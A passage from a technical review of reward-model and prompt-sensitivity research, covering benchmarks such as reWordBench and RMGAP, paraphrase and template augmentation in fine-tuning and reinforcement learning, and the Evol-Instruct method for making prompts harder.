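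A developer also can't rely on RewardBench to choose the reward model. The 13B model with the best RewardBench score produced a weaker policy than the 13B model with the worst. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor, found a related problem with some reward models that came from a different model family than the policy or had learned from prompts unlike those in the policy's training. These models scored well on the benchmark and were good at picking the best of several finished responses, but policies trained on their scores with PPO performed worse. The comparison groups both kinds of mismatch together, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the prompts.

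### The same request in different words

A reward model may react to wording, so it can give a paraphrase a different reward even when the preference label stays the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured this in *reWordBench* by altering RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten of RewardBench's leading reward models. The changes ranged from ordinary ones, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or a translation into Spanish and back, to more artificial ones, such as adding ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Most changed both the prompt and the responses.

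Accuracy fell for both large and small reward models, in some cases below the 50% expected from guessing. The model that ranked first among the seven ordinary reward models on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

RewardBench's mathematics items are flawed because the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, accuracy fell from over 95% to as little as 73%, so some of the original score came from recognising the layout.

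Wu and colleagues then tried to repair the problem by training on paraphrases. Their data consisted of conversations with a numerical rating $s$ for each response $y$, and they had a language model write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of every response. One reward model learned from the paraphrases as extra examples with the same rating. Another had a penalty for giving the two versions different scores:

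$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

With $\alpha$ set to 10, a one-point gap between the two versions adds ten times as much to the loss as a one-point error in the original's score. If the rating is 4, scoring the original 4 and the other version 3 gives a loss of 10, while scoring both 3.5 gives a loss of 0.25. The penalty therefore pushes the reward model towards consistency even when that makes its score for the original less accurate.

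Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on the original items, followed by accuracy on the altered ones.

| Items | No paraphrases | Paraphrases as extra examples | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

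The penalty roughly halved the drop on chat items, from 15.3 points to 7.9, but only 4.3 points of that reduction came from higher accuracy on the altered items. The other 3.1 came from lower accuracy on the originals. On safety items, accuracy was lower on both the original and altered versions, perhaps because the training conversations included no safety examples.

On items altered only by paraphrasing, the penalty cut the drop from 5.0 points to 1.4 on chat items and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety items. But the drop barely changed on difficult chat items (6.6 points before, 6.4 after) and grew slightly on reasoning items. The penalty also reduced the average drop from the other kinds of change on all four sets of items, although the reward model had not been trained on those changes. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 64 responses or to select fine-tuning data,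 a model judge preferred the results from the version with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons.

All of this concerns paraphrased responses. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts, which worked less well in preliminary experiments.

### The same responses to a different request

The 50-word limit is harder for a reward model than a paraphrase, because the model has to reverse its ranking when the request changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models and model judges can do this. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and, for each response, a prompt that makes it the right choice. In one item, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety talk for teenagers. Each prompt also comes in two other wordings.

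Under this design, a scorer that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly half the pairs right and pick the right response a quarter of the time. It would also be perfectly consistent across wordings. The table compares this calculated baseline with two of the strongest systems in the test.

| Scorer | Right on a pair | Right among four | Same ranking in all three wordings |
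|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B as a judge, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B as a judge, scoring one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The best reward model clearly uses the request, but it still ranks three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Rewording the request changes its ranking in 42% of cases, counting even a swap between the two worst responses. The judge has roughly thirty times as many parameters, but when it ranked four responses at once, it was only about as accurate as the reward model and its rankings were far less stable. Scoring each response separately made the judge more stable but less accurate.

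A DPO policy also gives every response an implied score, $s_\theta(x,y)$. Zhou and Li compared the implied score of a Tulu 3 DPO policy with a Tulu 3 reward model built on the same base. The reward model got 62.7% of pairs right and the implied score got 55.4%, only a little above the baseline. This is only one pair of models, but the result is a reason to be careful about using a DPO policy to label its own new prompts.

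Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the items vary style but not hard limits such as a word count. Zhou and Li didn't test whether a reward model that does better on their items trains a better policy.

### Harder prompts and conflicting rankings

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for prompts on which reward models disagree. They took prompts from six existing benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them into harder and more varied versions, partly so that the prompts would not be in any reward model's training data. For each of 1,000 prompts, they collected responses from five language models. For every two of the ten reward models they compared, they selected the ten response pairs on which the two disagreed most and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which response was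 better.

The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its cases, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 24.9%. In each case two reward models prefer different responses and the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average over all ten models is bound to be close to 50%. The test is good for comparing two reward models on cases where they disagree, but it can't measure how often either is wrong on ordinary ones. The 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the worst model is wrong about three-quarters of new prompts.

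The ranking differed substantially from the one on *RewardBench 2*, where the last-placed model had done much better. It also conflicts with Zhou and Li's results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate reward model in their test but came seventh here, and the model that came last here was close behind it in theirs. Different preferences about length may partly explain this. In several examples that Luo and colleagues describe, the reward model favoured a short answer and the judge favoured a detailed one. Zhou and Li's prompts state what style the user wants, which an ordinary question does not.

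The judge agreed with the majority verdict of three researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 of these contested pairs. It seems much more reliable than the unstable judges in Zhou and Li's test, but comparing two responses is easier than ordering four. Developers who plan to label new prompts with a model judge are probably safer asking it to compare pairs.

### Adding data where the reward is weak

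If the reward model fails on some prompts more than others, a developer could concentrate new data on those prompts. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *It Takes Two*, using Llama 2 models and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They first had people compare two policies' responses to 1,000 questions. The best reward model agreed with the human choice about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Replacing the 7B base model with a 70B one did not change this rate.

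On the same set of questions, the reward model distinguished good stored answers from bad ones almost as well as on its own test data, but it failed on answers that the policies wrote. The prompts alone did not cause the failure. The reward can therefore be unreliable even on a familiar prompt if the responses are of a new kind.

Their measure, SEAM, estimates this mismatch for each prompt without human help. It needs a reference answer $y^+$ and a set of worse answers $y_i$, and it combines how likely the policy is to write each worse answer with how far the reward model overrates it:

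$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i P(y_i \mid x)\,\max\{r(x,y_i) - r(x,y^+),\,0\}$$

Lu, Shen and colleagues obtained the worse answers in three ways. They had GPT-4 write poor answers, took good answers to 30 similar questions, or used an automatic attack that swaps words until the reward model makes a mistake. GPT-4's answers worked best. The attack worked worst, mainly because it produced garbled text that the policy would almost never write.

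In practice, they replaced the probability with its length-adjusted logarithm, which makes the measure negative, and treated the lowest scores as the worst mismatches. Taken literally, this means that an overrated answer the policy would almost never write lowers the score more than an equally overrated answer it writes often, although the frequent answer does more harm in training.

In the augmentation experiment, Lu, Shen and colleagues took the 20% of prompts with the lowest scores. For each prompt, they made five new examples for the policy's supervised training and five new preference pairs for the reward model. In each pair, the preferred response is the right answer and the rejected response is a good answer to a similar question. In the email example, the rejected response might be an excellent summary of a different email. Since the correct label is known in advance, the pairs don't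 need an annotator or a judge.

Two controls applied the same procedure, one to a random 20% of prompts and the other to every prompt. Choosing prompts by SEAM beat the random choice and did about as well as augmenting every prompt, with a fifth of the new data. The advantage over random choice shows that the gain came from which prompts were chosen and not just from having more data. But the experiment changed the policy's training and the reward model's training together, so it can't show which change helped.

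Deleting the same low-scoring prompts from reinforcement learning also helped, by about 4.5%, while deleting a random 20% of prompts made no significant difference. So training on a prompt with an unreliable reward can be worse than leaving it out. All these results come from one kind of question, with GPT-4 grading the answers.

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, choose preference pairs instead of prompts. For each pair, they calculate the margin $\Delta_i$, the preferred response's score minus the other's. In every round of training, pair $i$ receives a share of the new data equal to

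$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\tau|\Delta_i|}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau|\Delta_j|}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours small margins. If $\tau$ is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.1 gets about 18 times as much as a pair with a margin of 3. A small model paraphrases the responses, and every new pair inherits the old label. Three paraphrases of each response turn one pair into 16.

The argument for small margins is that close pairs carry the most information. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss, which determines how precisely a pair can help estimate the reward model's parameters, is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. But the formula for $q_i$ uses the absolute value of the margin, so a pair that the reward model confidently ranks in the wrong order gets as little new data as one it confidently ranks in the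 right order. Annotators are also most likely to disagree on close pairs, and if the original label is wrong, the method copies the mistake 15 times.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their method against no augmentation, against an equal share of paraphrases for every pair, and against West-of-N, which makes new pairs from the best and worst of many sampled responses. On three preference datasets, their reward model ranked the most test pairs correctly. The effect on policies was small. In six comparisons with the equal-share method, policies trained on their reward model's scores won 51% to 58% of the time, and five of the six win rates were 53% or less. Even with 1,000 test prompts, the margin of error on each win rate would be about three points. The policies had only about a billion parameters, and the judge was a 3B model. A revised version, *MARS* (2026), also takes into account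 how much the two responses in a pair differ in meaning, and reports gains on RewardBench and on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

The method never changes the prompts, so it can't prepare a reward model for a new topic such as the laboratory result. The contested cases do include new prompts, and Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of these cases, labelled by the judge. Its overall score on *RewardBench 2* rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. Mathematics improved by 4.5 points, but safety fell by 1.6 and the ability to recognise on-topic answers fell by 5.4. Luo and colleagues attribute the declines to the small size and narrow coverage of the new data.

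## Does training on reworded prompts make a model robust to wording?

Paraphrases are the easiest prompts to add, because the original answer or preference label usually still applies. In supervised fine-tuning, they can remove almost all of a model's sensitivity to wording if the model had seen only one phrasing of each task. For models that learn many tasks at once, the gains are smaller and depend on the measure. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, varied wording has raised accuracy in mathematics, but the evidence that it makes answers more consistent is weaker. None of the studies below used preference pairs or a learned reward model for training, so their results apply to preference training only by analogy.

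### Writing and filtering paraphrases

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* gives a full recipe that the company uses to make its Nemotron language models less sensitive to wording. Early versions were sensitive to small changes in the instructions around a question. In one example, accuracy was 82% after "Select the best answer", 78% after "Choose the correct option" and 74% after "Which of the following is true?" The largest swings reached 15 points. Some of these errors occurred when a model solved the problem but laid out its answer in a way that the grading program didn't recognise.

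The recipe leaves each question alone and varies the two instructions around it. One is general, such as "Read the question carefully and select the best option." The other sets the answer format, such as putting the chosen letter in double brackets. NVIDIA's staff wrote five general instructions and ten format instructions, which make 50 combinations. For each new prompt, a program picks one of these combinations and a random value on each of six axes:

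| Axis | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence type | 3 | command, question |
| Tone | 5 | formal, encouraging |
| Strictness | 3 | low, high |
| Length | 3 | concise, detailed |
| Subject area | 3 | science, humanities |
| Order of the parts | 8 | format instruction before or after the question |

The axes have 3,240 combinations. A language model, Qwen3-235B, then writes a general instruction in the randomly chosen style, paraphrases the format instruction and joins the parts. A model asked for variety without these random choices tends to write in a narrow range of styles.

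Model judges then decide, yes or no, whether each prompt's format instruction requires the intended format, whether it matches the pattern that a program will use to extract the answer, and whether the whole prompt is coherent. Between 15% and 20% of prompts fail at least one check. Another judge grades the general instruction from 0 to 3, and the recipe keeps prompts that score at least 2. In NVIDIA's published code, the same model writes and judges the prompts. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which presents the software behind the recipe, advises using different models where possible, because a judge may miss the same flaws as the writer.

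Even a separate judge can miss changes in meaning. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword instructions for robots. They kept a paraphrase only if another model judged it equivalent and its embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, was close enough to the original's. One of the researchers then read 240 of these paraphrases and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that a preference label copied from the original prompt to a paraphrase may be wrong.

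Templates written by people need checking too. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) started from a public collection of human-written templates and removed those that no longer fitted their dataset, changed the kind of task or could not be solved. One rejected template required the model to say what a question about the Eiffel Tower's location was asking for. The expected answer was "other location", a category name that was not in the prompt.

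### Mixing the new wording into training

NVIDIA adds the varied prompts to its existing training data. Each multiple-choice question has a 25% chance of getting one standard instruction and a 75% chance of getting a random one from a pool of about 1,000. If 90% of the questions had the standard instruction, the training data would have too little variation and the model would stay sensitive to wording, while at 5% it would have too few examples of the format the model is officially expected to use. NVIDIA chose 25% after internal tests.

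The recipe is used for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, each format instruction comes with a fixed search pattern, so a program can find the answer in whichever format the prompt requested. But in supervised fine-tuning, if a prompt asks for double brackets and the stored answer uses a box, the model learns to ignore the request. The published steps don't include rewriting the stored answers.

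Greco and colleagues report that sensitivity to wording roughly halved in Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA trained with this recipe. They measured it on four sets of questions on graduate-level science, general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming. But they describe no control run with unvaried prompts, so other changes in training may account for some of the improvement. The recipe also combines paraphrases with real changes to the required output, which probably do more than paraphrases to train the model to attend to the prompt.

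### A matched comparison

Li, Tan and colleagues ran a control in a study that focused on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter language model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Its developers had fine-tuned it on demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, each with one fixed instruction. When Li, Tan and colleagues reworded those instructions, its success rate fell from 85.6% to 47.6%.

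They then gave OpenVLA 2,000 more steps of supervised training on the same demonstrations, replacing each instruction with one of 210 paraphrases. The control used the same demonstrations, settings and number of steps but kept the original instructions. The table shows how often each version succeeded from the same 250 starting positions.

| Version | Original instructions | Paraphrases | Withheld phrasings |
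|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |

Rewording therefore changed success by +2.0 points after training on paraphrases and by −32.0 points in the control. Repeating both runs with another random seed gave changes of −2.0 and −36.8 points. Neither version was trained on the withheld phrasings, which were politer and wordier, so the model had not just memorised 210 new instructions. Success on the original instructions fell slightly in both versions, which suggests that the extra training, not the paraphrases, caused the drop.

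Training on paraphrases also helped with kinds of rewording that were absent from training, but less completely. Before the extra training, changes in sentence structure lowered performance by 48.0 points, and typing errors and odd capitalisation lowered it by 28.8. After training on paraphrases that included new structures but no typing errors, the drops were 2.4 and 6.8 points.

A robot may also be unaffected by rewording because it ignores its instructions. In one set of tasks, a stronger model, OpenVLA-OFT, fetched the original task's object 96% of the time even when the instruction named a different one, because it could infer the task from the scene. To rule this out for the retrained OpenVLA, Li, Tan and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene. It completed the original task only 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% before the extra training, so its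 behavior still depended on the instructions.

The same check would be useful for chatbots. A model that gives the same summary of an email for every paraphrase of a request might also give that summary when the user asks only for the deadlines.

Li, Tan and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without training. They gave the original model three paraphrases at every step and used whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two. This succeeded 53.2% of the time, not reliably better than the 47.6% for one paraphrase. Combining several answers only removes errors that differ between paraphrases, not an error that all the unfamiliar phrasings cause.

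Ten fixed instructions are an extreme case, and most chatbots have been trained on far more varied language before preference training. OpenVLA-OFT already handled rewording better. On the tasks where it did depend on the instruction, paraphrases lowered its success by 10.4 points. Training on paraphrases removed this drop, while the control still lost 10.0 points. But the extra training also lowered its success on the original instructions by about three points, so a model that is already fairly robust has less to gain and can get worse at the original wording.

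### Average scores and individual answers

Comparing the average scores of different templates can hide much of a model's sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers one of two questions correctly only with template A and the other only with template B. Both templates score 50%, even though changing the template changes whether each answer is correct.

Sadrieh therefore measures the variance for each example. If $s_{j,l}$ is the score on example $j$ with template $l$, $\bar s_j$ is the average over its $k$ templates, and the variance is

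$$v_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_{j,l}-\bar s_j)^2$$

In the two-question example, $v_j$ is 0.25 for each question, the highest possible value for scores between 0 and 1. Sadrieh's main measure leaves out examples that the model fails with every template, since their variance is zero.

When Sadrieh compared the templates' average scores instead of their scores on individual examples, the spread between the best and worst template shrank by 54% on average. The best template varies from question to question, so a developer usually can't solve the problem by finding one good template.

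Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared training methods on four open models, all using supervised fine-tuning. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with kinds of task absent from training. They scored each answer by how much of its wording matched a reference answer in the same order. The next table gives scores out of 100 for training with one template per dataset and with all the available templates. In the all-template training shown here, each batch of examples used a single template.

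| Model | Training | Average | Worst template | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | One template | 51.4 | 30.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | One template, five passes | 51.9 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | All templates | 56.3 | 44.9 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | One template | 47.9 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | One template, five passes | 49.4 | 24.2 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | All templates | 53.4 | 36.3 | 27.1 |
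| Qwen3-8B | One template | 63.4 | 41.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | All templates | 65.3 | 46.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One template | 63.9 | 51.9 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All templates | 64.5 | 49.3 | 23.0 |

Training on all templates takes more steps because each example appears several times. The five-pass runs use a single template for roughly as many steps, and they produce only a small part of the gain. On Llama 3.2 1B, the worst-template score rose by 3.2 points with extra passes and by 15.3 points with varied templates.

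The two larger models gained less. On Llama 3.1 8B, varied templates slightly raised the average score but lowered the worst-template score. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst template scores was at least 40% of the average score for every training method.

The results for individual examples are even less encouraging. Sadrieh finds that mixing templates raises average scores but does not reliably lower the variance per example. In a separate experiment with the two small models, this variance tended to fall as the number of training templates grew, though the benefit of each extra template shrank. Varied templates can therefore make individual answers steadier, but not consistently across models and methods.

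This contradicts the robot study less than it seems to. Li, Tan and colleagues tested new wordings of the ten tasks the model had practised, whereas Sadrieh's main test combined new wordings with new kinds of task. When Sadrieh tested the models on new examples of familiar tasks with familiar templates, the advantage of varied training grew. The robot study also used a different measure, comparing average success under the original and reworded instructions. A model can have the same average under both while succeeding in different cases.

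### Conflicts between templates

Sadrieh looked for a cause in the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change training makes to each parameter. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on the same examples in several wordings, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs for 57% of its parameters. Averaging the gradients across wordings gave one about a fifth shorter than the typical gradient.

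Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each wording. It discards the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient and then, for each parameter, averages only the remaining entries that point in the stronger direction. If three wordings give one parameter gradients of +4, +3 and −2, ordinary training uses their average, about 1.7. Prompt-TIES drops the −2 and uses 3.5.

On the two small models, this roughly halved the variance per example compared with the other methods, but it also lowered the average score on Llama 3.2 1B. The advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only small sets of added parameters. More consistent answers were not always better. Of the six difficult examples Sadrieh inspected, Llama 3.2 1B answered four the same way under every wording, and one of those four answers was wrong.

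It is less clear that conflicting gradients harm ordinary training. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that putting every wording of an example in the same batch worked worse than using one template per batch, which they attribute to the conflicts. But the two methods' average scores differed by at most one point on each of the four models, and putting the wordings together gave a slightly better worst-template score on three of them. Sadrieh's thesis favours shuffling all templates and examples at random, while Sadrieh and Štefánik find one template per batch the most reliable for the worst case. Using several templates seems to matter more than how a developer schedules them.

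### Training the model to agree with itself

A more direct approach is to penalise the model for responding differently to two paraphrases. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a method called PPCL, which adds such a penalty to the usual supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p, p'), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,p') = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,m)$$

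Here $p$ and $p'$ are the model's output probabilities under the two wordings, $m$ is their average, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero whenever $p$ and $p'$ match, so only the ordinary loss encourages the correct answer. For example, a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under the other could bring the penalty to zero by answering "yes" half the time under both.

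PPCL's extra penalty made the Llama models' responses more consistent across wordings on familiar tasks, but not on new ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average divergence between wordings on familiar tasks was 0.024 with PPCL, compared with 0.032 after shuffling the templates alone. On new tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.084 without it.

Another method, CoIN, pulls together the model's internal representations of one example in different wordings and pushes apart those of different examples. It did this very effectively at the end of the correct answer, where its training loss applied. But a user supplies only the prompt, and at the end of the prompt CoIN separated the examples little or no better than simple template mixing did. When Sadrieh moved the loss to the end of the prompt, the representations there became much better separated, but scores didn't improve.

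In most of Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparisons, simple template mixing matched or beat both methods, though CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, by half a point. Li, Tan and colleagues also added a consistency penalty to their robot training and found no measurable benefit beyond that of the paraphrases. These experiments all used labelled answers. Other methods, such as Flip-Flop Consistency, use the model's own predictions as labels, so they can be used on prompts that nobody has answered. A consistency penalty may also be more useful for a reward model, since the one that Wu and colleagues tested made the reward model less sensitive to kinds of rewording it had not been trained on.

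### Varying the template in reinforcement learning

PrAg-PO, the method from Lu and colleagues that varies the instructions around a fixed set of mathematics problems, uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each time a problem comes up, it chooses a template at random and samples eight answers with it. The templates fall into four groups:

- Some ask for the reasoning and the answer in separate tagged passages.
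- Some ask for free-form reasoning with a clearly marked final answer.
- Some ask the model to check its solution in a tagged passage.
- Some start the response with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

All eight answers in a group share one template, so GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. Each answer gets one reward for correctness and another for following the template's format. A template with four required tags, for example, gives a quarter of a point for each tag that appears exactly once. Templates with no format requirement give every answer the same format reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

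The format reward can provide a signal even when all eight answers are correct, if some follow the format better than others. But if the two rewards have equal weight, a wrong answer that follows the format perfectly earns as much as a correct answer that ignores it completely.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B with 13 templates collected from open-source projects. For a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they expanded the set to 35, mostly with new templates written by a language model. They left out templates with instructions to check the work, because this model's responses already showed frequent self-doubt and those templates slightly lowered its training accuracy. More variety therefore doesn't always help, since an instruction that is harmless for one model can encourage unwanted behavior in another.

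### Why varied templates might help

The argument for PrAg-PO divides the gradient for template $k$ into a part that improves mathematics under any template and a part specific to that template:

$$G_k(\theta) = G_{\text{shared}}(\theta) + \xi_k(\theta)$$

With a single template, training follows the same $\xi_k$ at every step, and its effects accumulate. With $K$ templates, the average gradient is

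$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k(\theta) = G_{\text{shared}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k(\theta)$$

If the template-specific parts of an update point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the shared part makes up more of the update. Each PrAg-PO update uses 32 groups of answers, so it usually includes answers to many of the templates.

The template-specific parts of the gradient always average to zero if the shared part is defined as the average gradient, so the cancellation is not a strong assumption. The claim that this average improves a model's mathematics in general does need evidence. A habit that all the templates encourage will not cancel. Nearly all of them ask for the final answer in a box, for instance, so the method can't stop a model from becoming dependent on that request.

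This argument treats cancellation as a benefit, whereas Sadrieh treats it as a loss. Sadrieh's measurements are compatible with both views. If $K$ gradients have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $c$, their average has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

Sadrieh measured a similarity of about 0.54. With five templates, the formula gives a length of about 0.79, so the predicted loss is close to the measured loss of a fifth. The calculation can't show whether the cancelled part was useful learning or a habit tied to one template. It also comes from supervised fine-tuning, and gradients in reinforcement learning may behave differently.

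### Results on mathematics

Lu and colleagues compared PrAg-PO with GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the Kullback–Leibler penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely words. PrAg-PO includes both changes, so DAPO is the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of templates and format rewards. The models answered questions from five benchmarks using only their standard template.

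The table's benchmark average gives each benchmark equal weight, and its question average gives each question equal weight. Each PrAg-PO row is a different saved version of the model, identified by its training step.

| Model | Method | Benchmark average | Question average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PrAg-PO, step 2,720 | 45.2% | 50.9% |
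| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PrAg-PO, step 2,480 | 44.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | 54.4% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | PrAg-PO, step 1,100 | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | PrAg-PO, step 1,160 | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 48.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | PrAg-PO, step 1,520 | 56.2% | 60.7% |
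| Qwen3-1.7B | PrAg-PO, step 720 | 55.2% | 62.0% |

PrAg-PO's best benchmark average and best question average come from different versions of the model, and a developer can deploy only one. On Qwen3-1.7B, the version with the best benchmark average matches DAPO on the question average. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the version with the best question average matches DAPO on the benchmark average. The DeepSeek model is the only one with a version that clearly beats DAPO on both averages.

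Small benchmarks can also shift the first average substantially. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points and the benchmark average by 0.7. PrAg-PO leads DAPO by 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Lu and colleagues chose each method's best saved versions by their scores on these same benchmarks, and longer runs provide more versions to choose from.

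GRPO-style training with one template can collapse, meaning that accuracy improves for a while and then falls sharply. In these experiments, the single-template runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO could keep improving beyond 2,000. PrAg-PO delayed the collapse but didn't rule it out. A much stronger Kullback–Leibler penalty also delayed it, but accuracy was substantially lower.

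The templates were not enough on their own. When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards from training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy was consistently lower and collapsed after about 1,500 steps. Rewarded only for correctness, the model largely ignored the templates' instructions and wrote free-form reasoning instead.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PrAg-PO, then tested it with several prompt templates and found similar accuracy with each. But they don't report the same test for the models trained with GRPO or DAPO, which might have been just as consistent.

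### What a preference reward would change

Grouping answers by wording matters even more with a preference-based reward model, because its scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. Suppose two answers to the original request score 3 and 2, and two answers to a paraphrase score 2 and 1, even though the two pairs are equally good. In separate groups, the better answer to each prompt gets a positive advantage. In one combined group, the average is 2, so the worse answer to the original and the better answer to the paraphrase both get an advantage of zero. Training would then not reinforce the better answer to the paraphrase.

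Preference training also starts from a reference policy, which may itself be sensitive to wording. Suppose that the reward for each response is exactly the same under a prompt $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$. The solution of the RLHF objective then gives, for the paraphrase,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x')}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}\; e^{(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta}$$

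The original prompt has the same formula with $x$ in place of $x'$. Training multiplies the odds of the better response by the same factor in both cases, so it preserves any initial difference between the wordings. DPO has the same solution and therefore the same limitation.

For example, a reference policy might assign two summaries equal probability under the original request, but make the better one only a quarter as likely as the other under a paraphrase. If the better summary's reward is one point higher and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy chooses it over the other 73% of the time under the original and 40% under the paraphrase. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reward difference multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the policy chooses the better summary more than 99.9% of the time under both. A weak penalty can thus hide the reference policy's sensitivity to wording, but it also lets the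 policy exploit errors in the reward more. Using paraphrases during supervised fine-tuning makes the reference policy itself less sensitive, which avoids that trade-off.

These calculations describe the ideal solution, and a trained network may do better or worse on wordings absent from its training data. One could test this directly by training two policies with DPO on the same preference pairs for the same number of steps, with reworded prompts for only one of them, and then comparing their responses to paraphrases withheld from training and to similar-looking requests that call for a different response.

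## Does extending the task teach more than the original prompts do?

Extending a prompt changes the task, usually by making it harder, so it can teach a model things that a paraphrase can't. In preference training, extended prompts have worked about as well as new prompts written by people, and sometimes better. The more tightly controlled experiments, which use verifiable rewards, suggest that extended prompts help mainly because they are harder. A model that has stopped learning from a problem can learn from an extended version because it sometimes gets that version wrong. Extending a prompt that is already hard can reduce how much the model learns.

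### Rewriting prompts to be harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, the method on which much later work builds, for supervised fine-tuning. A language model rewrites an instruction, the same model answers the new version, and a filter removes rewrites that failed. The results can go through the process again. Five of its operations make a prompt harder. Applied to the request "Summarise this email for my manager", they might give:

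| Operation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Add a constraint | "Summarise this email for my manager in no more than 50 words." |
| Deepen the question | "Summarise this email for my manager and explain what it means for next quarter's budget." |
| Make it more specific | "Summarise this email for a warehouse manager who must approve overtime by noon." |
| Require more reasoning | "Work out which deadlines in this email conflict, then summarise it for my manager." |
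| Complicate the input | The original request, with a table of delivery dates added to the email |

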